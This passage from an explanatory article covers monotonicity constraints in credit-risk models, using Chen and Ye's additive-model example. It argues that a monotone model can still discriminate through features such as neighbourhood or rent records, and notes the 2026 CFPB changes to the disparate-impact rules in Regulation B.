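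That isn't always enough. *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) gives a small example using an additive model. One payment over 60 days late adds 0.3 to the predicted risk, and two add 0.4 in total. One payment 30 to 59 days late adds 0.2. A person with one of each has a predicted risk of 0.5, which falls to 0.4 if the less overdue payment also becomes over 60 days late.

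Ruling this out requires that an extra serious delay always add at least as much as an extra minor one, however many delays the person already has. In an additive model with smooth curves, this means that if the curve for serious delays is flat anywhere, the curve for minor delays can't rise at all. Chen and Ye therefore put the two features into a joint network, where the effect of one can depend on the other.

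### Monotone but unfair

Chen and Ye treat monotonicity as a form of fairness. It stops a model from rewarding later payment, but it doesn't prevent discrimination. A classifier that penalises applicants for the ethnic make-up of their neighbourhood can be monotone in that feature, and a minus sign then correctly describes the feature's effect everywhere.

Less obvious features can have a similar effect. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve's warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A lender could easily justify a monotone constraint on either, since a longer record of paid rent should mean less risk. The constraint wouldn't show whether the feature disadvantages a group whose members are less likely to have such records.

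In April 2026, the CFPB amended the parts of Regulation B that concern disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) describes the amendments as reducing protection. They took effect in July, and the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges them in court.
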